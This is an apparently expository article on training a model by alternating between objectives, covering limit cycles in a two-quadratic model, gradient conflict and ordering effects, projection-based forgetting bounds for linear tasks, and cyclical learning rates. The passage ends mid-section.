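# Training a model by alternating between objectives

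## What alternating training is, and a two-objective model of it

Alternating training trains one machine-learning model on several objectives in turn. The training program runs a number of steps on one objective, switches to the next, and returns to the first after the last. For example, a developer might train a language model for 500 steps on programming exercises, then for 50 steps on examples in which the right answer is to refuse a dangerous request, and then repeat. A run of consecutive steps on one objective is a *phase*, and one pass through all the phases is a *cycle*. The *period* is the number of steps in a cycle (550 here), and the *step allocation* is how those steps are divided among the objectives (ten to one here).

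Mixed training, by contrast, minimises a weighted sum of the losses, so every step serves all the objectives. Sequential training goes through each objective once, so it is an alternating schedule that stops after one cycle. Developers of open language models such as Llama 3 commonly work this way, training first on example answers and then on preferences between answers. If the second stage damages what the model learned in the first, mixing the two is the obvious remedy, but it uses more memory than alternation, which needs only one computation graph at a time (the record of operations from which the software works out the next update). Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that each objective needs its own graph, and that holding two takes a lot of memory for a large model.

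The long-run effect of alternating training is harder to predict than that of mixed training. The parameters might settle at a point that suits both objectives, swing between two points forever, diverge, or stay near the optimum of one objective while training on the other has no lasting effect. All four outcomes can occur in a model with a single parameter, and a page of algebra is enough to work out when each does.

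### Losses, gradient steps and forgetting

Training adjusts a model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine its output. A loss function L(w) gives each setting w of the parameters a score, which is low when the model does well on the objective's data. The gradient g of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, from w to w − h·g, where h is the step size, or learning rate.

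Each training step is computed from one objective alone but changes weights that the network uses for the others, so it can undo earlier learning. In 1989, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the seventeen sums that involve adding one (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the seventeen sums that involve adding two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the new ones, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth trial, the network answered none of the old sums correctly. McCloskey and Cohen named the effect catastrophic interference, and it is also called catastrophic forgetting. The effect persists in larger models. When Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned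 language models on one news article at a time, the loss on an article rose as training moved on to other articles.

A test of this kind can make forgetting look worse than it is. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French also reviews, measured how long a network took to *relearn* the old material. They often found that a network that failed every old item recovered them with very little retraining, though later studies found cases where recovery took more. Because an alternating schedule always returns to each objective, relearning time matters at least as much as the amount forgotten.

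With language models, a few objectives come up again and again. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers, and its loss is the average of −log π(y|x) over a set of prompts with good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Its loss is the average of

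−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the reference does. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model, called the policy, writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy π and a reference π₀, an earlier version of the model. The divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as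 the policy moves away. Fernando and colleagues argue that this penalty cannot prevent forgetting, because the data change between phases. The penalty compares the policy and reference on the current phase's prompts, so the model's behavior on the other phase's prompts can still drift.

### Two quadratic losses

Take one parameter w and two losses:

L₁(w) = (a₁/2)(w − m₁)²

L₂(w) = (a₂/2)(w − m₂)²

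L₁ is lowest at m₁ and L₂ at m₂. The curvatures a₁ and a₂ set how sharply each loss rises away from its optimum. Each cycle takes K₁ steps on L₁ and then K₂ steps on L₂, all with step size h. If m₁ and m₂ differ, no value of w is optimal for both losses, so the objectives conflict.

The gradient of L₁ is a₁(w − m₁). One step on L₁ therefore multiplies the distance from m₁ by 1 − h·a₁, and a whole phase multiplies it by

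r₁ = (1 − h·a₁)^K₁

Similarly, a phase on L₂ multiplies the distance from m₂ by r₂ = (1 − h·a₂)^K₂. A phase barely moves the parameter when its r is near 1 and moves it almost all the way to that phase's optimum when r is near 0.

Now suppose training has fallen into a loop in which w equals u at the end of every phase on L₁ and v at the end of every phase on L₂. Then

u = m₁ + r₁(v − m₁)

v = m₂ + r₂(u − m₂)

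and substituting one equation into the other gives

u = [(1 − r₁)m₁ + r₁(1 − r₂)m₂] / (1 − r₁r₂)

v = [(1 − r₂)m₂ + r₂(1 − r₁)m₁] / (1 − r₁r₂)

The swing, the distance between the two end-of-phase points, is

|v − u| = |m₂ − m₁|·(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

It vanishes only if the optima coincide or one of the phases has no effect. So with conflicting objectives and a constant step size, the parameter never converges to a single point, and at best settles into a limit cycle.

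If two runs begin a cycle at different points, the phase on L₁ multiplies their difference by r₁, and the whole cycle multiplies it by r₁r₂. If one of the runs is already on the limit cycle, the other run's distance from it is therefore multiplied by r₁r₂ in every cycle, wherever it began. The run converges to the limit cycle if r₁r₂ is below 1 in absolute value, and can diverge only if it is above 1. That can happen only if the step size is too large for at least one of the losses (h·a above 2, so that every step overshoots and lands further away). Even then, the steps on the other loss can prevent divergence. With h = 0.1, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 25, each step on L₂ multiplies the distance from m₂ by −1.5. Ten steps on L₁ per cycle are enough to compensate for two such steps, since r₁r₂ is then 0.78, but not for three, which make it −1.18.

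The table gives four schedules for m₁ = 0, m₂ = 1, a₁ = a₂ = 1 and h = 0.1.

| Steps on L₁, L₂ | End of phase on L₁ | End of phase on L₂ | Swing | Distance to limit cycle left after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 10, 10 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 50, 50 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.003% |
| 1, 9 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 35% |

All four schedules approach their limit cycles at the same rate, 10% per step. Long cycles look faster in the last column only because they contain more steps.

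With single-step phases the parameter hovers around 0.5, which is the minimum of L₁ + L₂. This holds more generally. When the phases are short and the steps small, r₁ is close to 1 − h·a₁K₁ and r₂ to 1 − h·a₂K₂, and both end points approach

(K₁a₁m₁ + K₂a₂m₂) / (K₁a₁ + K₂a₂)

which is the minimum of the weighted sum K₁L₁ + K₂L₂. Fast switching is thus approximately mixed training, with the step allocation supplying the weights. Fernando and colleagues use a randomised version of the same idea: at each step their program chooses DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise, so that the average step follows the gradient of the sum with weights λ and 1 − λ.

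With fifty steps per phase, the weights no longer matter. Both r₁ and r₂ are close to zero, so each phase runs almost to its own optimum whatever the curvatures, and the last phase determines the final model. L₁ rises from nearly zero to 0.495 during each phase on L₂, whereas mixed training with equal weights would hold both losses at 0.125. Ten-step phases fall in between, with L₁ moving between 0.03 and 0.27. The two losses then sum to 0.31 at the end of either phase, compared with 0.25 for the mixed solution.

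L₂ dominates in the schedule with one step on L₁ and nine on L₂. The parameter stays near m₂, L₁ never drops below 0.36, and L₂ never exceeds 0.012. Alternation itself contributes little to this, because mixed training with weights of one to nine would have settled at 0.9, within the small range the parameter cycles through. A difference in curvature has the same effect as a difference in steps. With equal allocation and a₂ nine times a₁, fast switching with small steps also ends up around 0.9, so a developer who splits the steps evenly can still get a lopsided result.

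When the steps are small, the swing is roughly h·|m₂ − m₁|·K₁a₁K₂a₂/(K₁a₁ + K₂a₂), which is proportional to the step size. Similar behavior occurs beyond this example. *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2015) surveys methods that cycle through the terms of a sum, taking one gradient step per term. At a constant, sufficiently small step size, the points within a cycle typically converge to different limits, even in linear least squares, and the size of the oscillation is roughly proportional to the step size. Shrinking the steps over time, for instance in proportion to 1/k at step k, can restore convergence to a stationary point of the sum, but progress near the end is slow. According to Bertsekas, cycling has the advantage far from the solution, because the gradient of any one term points roughly the right way there and takes much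 less computation than the full gradient.

Having only one parameter is a severe restriction. A large network usually has many settings that minimise a given loss, and some of them may also minimise the other loss. For linear classifiers, *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) proves that if a single classifier can separate the data of every task, cycling through the tasks with a small enough step size drives every loss to zero. One pass may not find such a solution. Fernando and colleagues built a toy problem with two parameters, one preference pair and one SFT example, in which both losses are low in one region of parameter space. They trained on DPO until its loss was low, then on SFT, and the parameters ended far from that region.

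### How a step on one objective changes the other

The quadratic example has exact formulas, and real networks do not. For a single small step, though, calculus gives an answer that holds for any smooth losses. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of L₁ and L₂ at the current parameters. After a step on L₁,

L₂(w − h·g₁) ≈ L₂(w) − h·(g₁·g₂)

where g₁·g₂ is the inner product of the gradients. If it is positive, the step on L₁ lowers L₂ too. If it is negative, the step raises L₂, and this rise is forgetting at its smallest scale. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, accordingly define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative.

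In the quadratic example, the inner product is a₁a₂(w − m₁)(w − m₂), which is positive outside the interval between the optima m₁ and m₂ and negative inside it. In a run that starts at w = 5, training on either objective therefore helps the other at first. The objectives begin to conflict only when w enters the interval, and they conflict from then on. At w = 0.526 on the fastest schedule, the formula predicts that a step on L₁ will raise L₂ by 0.0249. The true rise is 0.0263, and the difference comes from the curvature of L₂.

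So whether two objectives conflict depends on the current parameters as well as on the objectives. Measurements on real networks fit this. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (Jeong and Yoon, 2025) uses inter-task affinity, the fraction by which a step on one task reduces another task's loss. To first order, this is h·(g₁·g₂)/L₂. The paper reports that affinity varies so much during training that an average can misrepresent how two tasks relate.

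Researchers disagree about how much harm negative inner products do. Yu and colleagues argue that they are harmless on their own, because a step along the sum of the gradients still lowers the sum of the losses. They attribute the harm to cases where one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high. The gain on the dominant task is then smaller than the gradients suggest, and the damage to the weaker one is larger. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. *GTA* (2025) applies the same cosine test to the SFT and RL losses of a language model, and keeps only the RL part of the update when the two conflict. However, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the frequency of conflicting gradients during training did not correlate well with model performance. All of this work concerns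 updates that combine the objectives, where conflicting components partly cancel before the weights change. In an alternating schedule, nothing cancels within a phase. The inner product still predicts how much the next step will make the model forget, even if it turns out to be a poor guide to the final model's quality.

### The effect of order

The first-order formula treats a step on L₁ followed by a step on L₂ as equivalent to the reverse. They differ slightly, because the second step uses a gradient from a point that the first step has already moved. Let H₁ and H₂ be the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes from place to place. Stepping on L₁ first, the program meets the gradient g₂ − h·H₂g₁ at its second step, so the pair of steps leads to

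w − h(g₁ + g₂) + h²·H₂g₁

and the reverse order leads to

w − h(g₁ + g₂) + h²·H₁g₂

up to terms in h³. The difference between the two end points is h²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂). *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) identifies the expression in brackets with the Lie bracket of the two gradient flows, a standard tool of differential geometry for measuring how far two motions fail to commute. For the two quadratics it comes to h²a₁a₂(m₂ − m₁), or 0.01 with the numbers above, from any starting point: whichever loss comes second leaves the parameter slightly nearer to its own optimum. Small as the term is, it can be informative. According to *Commutator Memory* (2026), Sweeney showed that the inner product of the bracket with the gradient of an evaluation loss predicts which order of training works better across several sets of domains.

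Averaging over both orders cancels the bracket and leaves a different second-order term:

(h²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = (h²/2)·∇(g₁·g₂)

The equality follows from the product rule. Compared with one joint step along g₁ + g₂, a pair of alternating steps moves the parameters slightly further in the direction that increases the inner product. This is movement towards regions where the gradients agree and a step on one objective does less harm to the other.

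*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derives this term to explain Reptile, an algorithm that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. Reptile picks a task, takes k gradient steps on it, moves the stored starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats with another task. With k = 1, this is ordinary training on the average loss. With more steps, the agreement term appears. Its weight relative to the ordinary gradient is h(k − 1)/2, so it grows with both the step size and the number of steps. The expansion is valid only while h·k stays small. Nichol and colleagues take the inner product between batches of data from the *same* task, so they interpret the term as encouraging generalisation within a task. The same algebra applies to two different objectives, but their experiments do not test that case.

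The term that favors agreement between gradients has very little effect in the quadratic example. A joint step on L₁ + L₂ multiplies the distance from the midpoint by 0.8, and the average of the two alternating orders multiplies it by 0.81. The term slightly slows the approach to a compromise and can't lead to a better one, because the gradients disagree everywhere between the optima. It could matter more in a large network, where many parameter settings have nearly the same total loss but differ in how well the gradients agree.

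In *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, Dherin (2023) analyses the same terms by asking which smooth downhill path the discrete steps follow. For a joint step on L₁ + L₂, the path descends a slightly altered loss with the extra term (h/2)(g₁·g₂). Descending this term moves the model towards places where the gradients *disagree*. For two successive steps, h/2 times the bracket replaces this term. The effect of alternation is therefore better described as mostly avoiding a bias towards disagreement that joint steps have. Dherin also conjectures that the bracket contributes to catastrophic forgetting, but offers no experiment.

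In a schedule with a fixed order, the bracket does not average out. Its sign depends on which phase has just ended, so it shifts the parameter towards m₂ after a phase on L₂ and towards m₁ after a phase on L₁. This is the limit cycle in the first row of the table, where the parameter alternates between 0.474 and 0.526, on either side of 0.5.

Jeong and Yoon offer some evidence that fast alternation can do better than mixed training on real problems. Their algorithm sorts tasks into groups with high affinity and updates the groups one after another within each batch. It outperformed earlier methods that update all the tasks together. They attribute the gain to the parameters that serve only one task, which learn better when their group is updated separately. The algorithm also keeps revising the groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from alternating and how much from good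 grouping.

The second-order results assume plain gradient steps. Most large models are trained with optimisers that keep a running average of past gradients, so gradients from one phase directly affect updates in the next. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) argues that the effect of order then scales with h rather than h², and cites measurements in which sensitivity to order grew with momentum and collapsed when the experimenters reset the optimiser's state.

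## Linear tasks learned in a fixed cycle

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out what alternating training does when the tasks share a solution, which the two quadratic losses did not. They used linear regression, the simplest model that allows a shared solution. Their motivating example is a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car. The developers can drive the car in only one country at a time, so they train the detector until it works there, ship the car to the next country, and may later return to the first.

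The model has d parameters, collected in a vector w, and predicts w·x for an input x. A task consists of a matrix X, whose rows are the inputs, and a vector y of correct outputs. Its loss is the sum of the squared errors, ‖Xw − y‖². Each task has fewer than d independent rows, so infinitely many values of w bring its loss to zero. These values form a flat set (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), called the task's solution set. Evron and colleagues assume that all the solution sets have a point in common. They scale the problem so that the shortest shared solution, w*, has length at most 1 and multiplying a vector by any task's X never lengthens it. Training starts at w = 0, and each phase runs gradient descent on one task until its loss reaches zero.

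Forgetting after k phases is defined here as the average loss, at that point, on the tasks trained in those phases. Each task's loss was zero at the end of its own phase, so this is also the average increase in loss since then.

### Each phase is a projection

The gradient of the loss is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the rows of X. Gradient descent can therefore move the parameters only along the rows, and the rows are perpendicular to the solution set. So the phase ends at the point of the solution set closest to where the phase began:

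w_t = w_{t−1} + X⁺(y − Xw_{t−1})

Here X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which turns an error in the outputs into the smallest change of parameters that corrects it. Since y = Xw*, subtracting w* from both sides gives

w_t − w* = P(w_{t−1} − w*), with P = I − X⁺X

The matrix P is a projection that removes the part of a vector in the span of the rows of X and leaves the rest unchanged. Training applies one such projection after another to the initial error. These projections never lengthen a vector, so the distance to the shared solution never grows, whatever the order of the tasks.

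Mathematicians studied this process long before anyone connected it with forgetting. Von Neumann proved in 1933 that alternating between projections onto two subspaces converges to the point in their intersection nearest the start. Halperin extended the result in 1962 to a fixed cycle through any number of subspaces. *There is no variational characterization of the cycles* (Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti, 2011) recounts both results. In this setting, mixed training by gradient descent on the sum of all the losses would reach the same point from the same start, but would take a different amount of time.

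In 1937, Kaczmarz proposed the version with one example per task as a way to solve a system of linear equations one equation at a time. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, note that the first medical scanner used this method and that tomography software still does. Tasks with several examples correspond to the "block" Kaczmarz method, which solves a group of equations at each step.

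### Two tasks

Suppose the model has two parameters and each of two tasks has one example. The solution sets are then two lines that cross at w* at some angle θ. After the first phase the parameters lie on one of the lines, and every later phase multiplies their distance from w* by cos θ. Their distance from the other line is sin θ times their distance from w*. In the worst case the parameters are still at distance 1 from w* after the first phase, so after k phases the squared distance to the shared solution is

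(cos²θ)^(k−1)

and the forgetting is

½·(cos²θ)^(k−1)·sin²θ

The factor ½ appears because the task just trained has zero loss. In higher dimensions, two solution sets have several angles between them. Evron and colleagues prove that, after any number of full cycles, the largest value of this expression over the non-zero angles is a tight upper bound on forgetting.

| Angle | Forgetting after 2 phases | After 10 | After 100 | Distance to shared solution left after 100 |
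|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10° | 0.0146 | 0.0114 | 0.0007 | 22% |
| 1° | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 98.5% |

As the angle shrinks, the last column gets arbitrarily close to 100%, so no guarantee about the distance to the shared solution can hold for all data. Forgetting does have such a guarantee, because although a small angle slows training, it also puts a point on one line close to the other line, so the remaining error matters little. For a given number of phases k, forgetting is largest when sin²θ = 1/k, which means 45° after two phases, 18° after ten and 6° after a hundred. At that angle, forgetting is roughly 1/(2ek), with e ≈ 2.718, which doesn't depend on the data.

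A rougher version of the bound needs no trigonometry. Each phase moves the parameters at a right angle to the current task's solution set, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the move equals the fall in the squared distance to w*. The squared lengths of all the moves therefore add up to at most 1. With two tasks, the moves never get longer from the second phase on, because each later phase returns the parameters to the solution set they left one move earlier. It takes them to the nearest point of that set, which can't be further away than the point they left. After k phases, the squared length of the next move is therefore at most 1/k. The loss on the other task is no larger than that squared length, and the forgetting is at most half of it.

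In these formulas, how much two tasks interfere depends on both their similarity and the number of cycles. Two tasks cause no forgetting if their solution sets are the same or at right angles. After one cycle, forgetting is greatest when the solution sets are at 45°. After many cycles, it is greatest for tasks that are very similar but not identical, because their small initial forgetting hardly declines. An experiment that measures forgetting after one cycle could therefore rank pairs of tasks in the opposite order from one that measures it after fifty.

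### More tasks, and the order they come in

With three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, the argument about moves breaks down. The parameters were last on the target set T − 1 moves ago, where T is the number of tasks, so the next move can be as long as all of those together. Evron and colleagues still bound the worst-case forgetting after k phases, once k exceeds T², by the smaller of

T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k)

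where r is the largest number of independent rows in any task. The proof uses the total fall in squared distance over the next full cycle. From the end of one cycle, the parameters reach the m-th task's solution set within m moves, so the loss on that task is at most m times the cycle's total fall. What remains is to show that a late cycle can't have an unusually large fall, and this is where the slow rate 1/√k comes in.

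The same paper constructs tasks whose forgetting is at least T²/(24ek), so the factor T² cannot be avoided. If the schedule runs through the tasks forwards and then backwards, the worst-case forgetting is exactly of order T²/k. For an ordinary cycle, Kong and colleagues later proved an upper bound of order T³/k, which removes both the square root and the dependence on d but is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of order T.

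An example shows where the T² comes from. Suppose a cycle visits 128 lines through w* in a plane, each turned 1.4° from the one before, so that they are evenly spaced over half a turn. Each phase leaves 99.94% of the squared distance to w*, and a full cycle leaves 93%. As the cycle proceeds, the parameters rotate around w*. If they are at distance 1 when the first task's phase ends, then half a cycle later the direction from w* to the parameters is perpendicular to that task's line, and the task's loss has risen from 0 to 0.96.

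If each task is instead drawn at random from the same 128, the squared cosine of the angle between the current line and the next one is ½ on average, so each phase halves the expected squared distance. After ten phases, 0.1% of the initial squared distance remains on average, compared with 46% after ten full cycles in the fixed order.

Unlike a random order, a fixed order can thus keep neighbouring tasks similar forever, so that each phase achieves little. For tasks drawn at random with replacement, Evron and colleagues prove that expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where r̄ is the average number of independent rows per task. This bound doesn't depend on the number of tasks. They also ran both schedules on 128 two-dimensional tasks chosen to be hard for a cycle, and the random order caused less forgetting. Repetition matters too, because if the model trains on each task only once,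 in an order chosen by an adversary, forgetting can approach its maximum of 1 as the sequence gets longer, through the same kind of gradual turn.

What matters is the arrangement, though, and a fixed cycle can also be very good. Reorder the fan so that each line follows one at a right angle to it, and training reaches w* within two phases. More generally, if 128 single-example tasks are all perpendicular to one another, one cycle solves them all, whereas random draws need about 695 phases on average before every task has come up. Yu and Diakonikolas capture this in a bound for tasks with one example each. Scale all the inputs to length 1, and let S be the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between all pairs. After n cycles, the sum of the squared errors is at most

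(r − 1)·S·‖w*‖²/n

where r is now the number of independent equations in the whole system. The 2022 result, applied to the same case, has T²/2 in place of S. The new bound is never worse, and it is far better when the inputs are nearly perpendicular. A sharper form of it also depends on the order of the equations. The bound explains why users of tomography software often find the cyclic method faster than the random one, despite the theory for the worst case.

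### Faster rates for random order

The bound for random order still contained the dimension d, which is enormous for a large network. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues removed it in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025). They noticed that a whole phase, run to convergence, has the same effect as one gradient step of size 1 on a different loss, which is half the squared distance from w to the task's solution set. Random-order training is therefore stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a randomly drawn term of the total loss, and results about SGD carry over. Their bound on forgetting is of order k^(−1/4), whatever the dimension and the number of tasks. They also prove a bound of order T^(−1/4) for T tasks, each seen once, in random order, so shuffling a long enough sequence of tasks is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

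The exponent then improved quickly. Attia and colleagues reached k^(−1/2). In April 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* improved the rate to k^(−3/4), and two months later Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, reached 1/k, the best possible rate. Constants aside, these improvements lowered the bound after 10,000 phases from 0.1 to 0.0001. The 1/k proof came from two AI models. Gemini suggested a connection with operator theory, and ChatGPT found the argument.

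The *average* loss over a run had long been easy to bound. The expected loss after k phases is proportional to the expected fall in squared distance during the next phase, and those falls add up to at most the initial squared distance. Ruling out a large loss at the very end was harder. The new proof relies on the fact that a random run of k phases has the same statistics as a random run of k + 1 phases with any one phase deleted. The fall from phase k to phase k + 1 is therefore the average effect of k + 1 possible deletions. Dereziński and Dong show that these effects together have a size of at most 3, in suitable units, so the average is at most 3/(k + 1). This argument doesn't work for a fixed cycle, because deleting a phase breaks the cycle.

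*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave a simpler proof of the 1/k rate and extended it to other losses. If the losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom) and share a solution, the expected loss after k steps is of order 1/k, up to a factor of (log k)³, for any constant step size below the point at which single steps become unstable. The result covers random-order projection onto general convex sets, and therefore classification.

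### Classification

A classification task requires only that every example fall on the right side of a boundary. With labels y of +1 or −1, its solution set consists of all w for which y(w·x) is at least 1 on every example. This set is a region with flat faces, whereas a regression task's would be a line or a plane. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, study phases that minimise an exponential loss plus a weak proximal term, which penalises the squared distance from the previous phase's final parameters. As the penalty's weight goes to zero, the direction of the parameters approaches the one they would have if each phase projected them onto the next region.

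If the regions have a point in common and the tasks recur, cyclically or at random, these projections converge to a shared solution, and the remaining distance shrinks geometrically. Unlike in regression, this may not be the shortest shared solution, though it is at most twice as long as the shortest. Shorter solutions separate the classes by a wider margin, which theorists link to better performance on new data, so a classifier trained in a cycle can perform somewhat worse than one given mixed training, even when it fits every training example. The paper also warns against changing the penalty's weight from phase to phase, since this can prevent convergence to a shared solution.

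Real schedules rarely train each phase to convergence. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* covers phases with a fixed number of ordinary gradient steps. After J cycles with a small enough step size, the joint loss is at most of order (ln J)²/J. The average forgetting within a cycle is at most proportional to the square of that bound, so the forgetting bound shrinks faster than the loss bound. The forgetting bound is also proportional to the sum of the negative inner products between data points from different tasks. If there are none, the bound is zero, and training on the other tasks causes no net forgetting. This is the same inner-product test used for conflicting gradients, but one can run it on the data before training.

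### When no shared solution exists

So far a shared solution has always existed. Now suppose that each task can be solved by itself but no single setting of the parameters solves them all, for instance because two tasks require different outputs for the same input. Each phase still projects the parameters onto its task's solution set, but the sets have no common point for the parameters to converge to.

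A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (Censor and Zaknoon, 2018) reviews a theorem about two convex sets that Cheney and Goldstein proved in 1959. If alternating projections between the sets settle into a limit cycle, the cycle runs between a pair of points at which the sets are closest. The projections settle if, for example, one of the sets is closed and bounded in a finite-dimensional space. The swing then equals the gap between the sets, as it nearly did in the two-quadratic example with fifty steps per phase. The midpoint of the pair minimises the sum of the squared distances to the two sets, so a developer who trained on both squared distances at once, with equal weights, would end up halfway between the two ends of the cycle.

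With three or more sets, a limit cycle still exists under mild conditions, as Gubin, Polyak and Raik proved in 1967, but it no longer has such a simple description. Consider three regression tasks whose solution lines form a triangle with sides of length 1. If training projects onto the three lines in turn, it converges to a cycle that touches each side a third of the way along, measured from the corner shared with the previous line. Reversing the order moves each point to a third of the way from the other end of its side. The swing is 0.58 in every phase, and the total path length is 1.73. A path through the midpoints of the sides would have length 1.5, so the limit cycle does not minimise the distance travelled.

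Baillon and colleagues proved that, for three or more sets, no function Φ of one point from each set has exactly the limit cycles as its minimisers for every choice of convex sets. Mathematicians had been looking for such a function since the 1960s.

The proof uses three sets, A, B and C, where A is the single point 0. The schedule projects from C to B, from B to A, and from A back to C.

First let B also be a single point, z, and let C be any convex set. The only possible cycle consists of 0, z and the point of C nearest to 0. So for every C, Φ(0, z, ·) must have its minimum over C at the point nearest to the origin. Baillon and colleagues show that this forces Φ(0, z, ·) to be constant on almost every sphere around the origin, so the direction of the third point can't matter.

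Next let z have length 1, let B be the segment from −z to z, and let C be the single point ρz, with ρ greater than 1. Projecting from ρz onto B gives the nearer endpoint z, so Φ(0, z, ρz) must be smaller than Φ(0, −z, ρz). If C is the point −ρz instead, Φ(0, −z, −ρz) must be smaller than Φ(0, z, −ρz). But for almost every ρ, replacing ρz with −ρz leaves Φ unchanged, so the two inequalities contradict each other.

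The difficulty arises because each point of a cycle is the closest point in its set to the previous one, but need not be the closest to the next one. With two sets, the previous and next points are the same, so each point is the closest in its set to the other, and the cycle minimises the distance between the two sets.

For alternating training, the theorem means that cycling through three or more conflicting objectives, with each phase run to convergence, does not in general minimise any combined loss, however the objectives are weighted. For any particular collection of tasks, one can always construct a function with its minimum at the limit cycle, but no single formula does so for every collection. The theorem concerns convex sets in general, and its proof needs a line segment, which can't be the solution set of a regression task. A special formula for regression alone therefore remains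 possible.

Baillon and colleagues also give a method that does minimise a function. It has to store a separate copy of the parameters for each objective's set. In every round, it updates each copy by projecting the average of the others onto that copy's set. The copies converge to points that minimise the sum of the squared distances between them, and their average minimises the sum of the squared distances to the sets.

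### Smaller steps

A less demanding remedy is to stop each phase early. A partial projection moves the parameters a fraction ε of the way to the next solution set, where ε = 1 is a full projection. A short phase of gradient descent on a single example is a partial projection with ε = 1 − r, because it multiplies the distance to the solution set by the factor r of the two-quadratic model.

Censor and Zaknoon describe a 1983 result by Censor, Eggermont and Gordon for linear systems. For each small enough ε, the cyclic method still converges to a limit cycle. As ε goes to zero, that cycle shrinks to the point that minimises the sum of the squared distances to the solution sets. In the triangle, cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces the swing from 0.58 to 0.03, and all three points of the cycle then lie within 0.02 of the triangle's centre, which is the least-squares solution. With conflicting regression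 tasks, as with the two quadratics, short phases therefore approximate mixed training, but each phase makes less progress.

Small steps are still needed when the order is random. If the tasks have no shared solution, Schliserman and Koren's bound has a second term, proportional to the step size and to the average squared size of the individual gradients at the combined optimum. More training doesn't shrink this term. With the best step size for a run of k steps, the bound on excess loss is of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, instead of 1/k.

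In 2001, De Pierro conjectured that the small-step result holds for all convex sets, meaning that if a least-squares solution exists, the limit cycles converge to a least-squares solution as ε goes to zero. Later work confirmed this for any two sets, for flat sets such as the solution sets of regression, and under several other geometric conditions. *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture* (Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson, 2018) then gave three bounded convex sets in three-dimensional space for which the conjecture fails.

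Two of the sets are vertical segments of height 2. The third is a solid body with an edge that zigzags between the heights −1 and 1 infinitely often, in ever narrower turns. The least-squares solutions also form a vertical segment of height 2. For every ε there is exactly one limit cycle, and it lies in a horizontal plane. As ε shrinks, the cycle approaches the segment of solutions, but its height follows the zigzag and does not converge.

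Despite this failure, the sum of the squared distances approaches its minimum, and only the choice among equally good solutions remains undecided. The failure can still affect a developer who lowers the step size ε during training, which is the usual way to stop oscillation. Cominetti and colleagues point out that if ε falls in suitably chosen stages, with enough cycles at each stage to get close to the limit cycle for that ε, a single run keeps moving up and down the segment forever.

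## Cyclical learning rates, cyclical penalties and momentum

Lowering the step size is the usual way to settle an oscillating run, but some well-known schedules keep raising it again. Smith (2015), in *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks*, proposed letting the learning rate climb from h_min to h_max over s steps and fall back over the next s. At step t of the cycle, the rate is

h(t) = h_min + (h_max − h_min)·(1 − |t/s − 1|)

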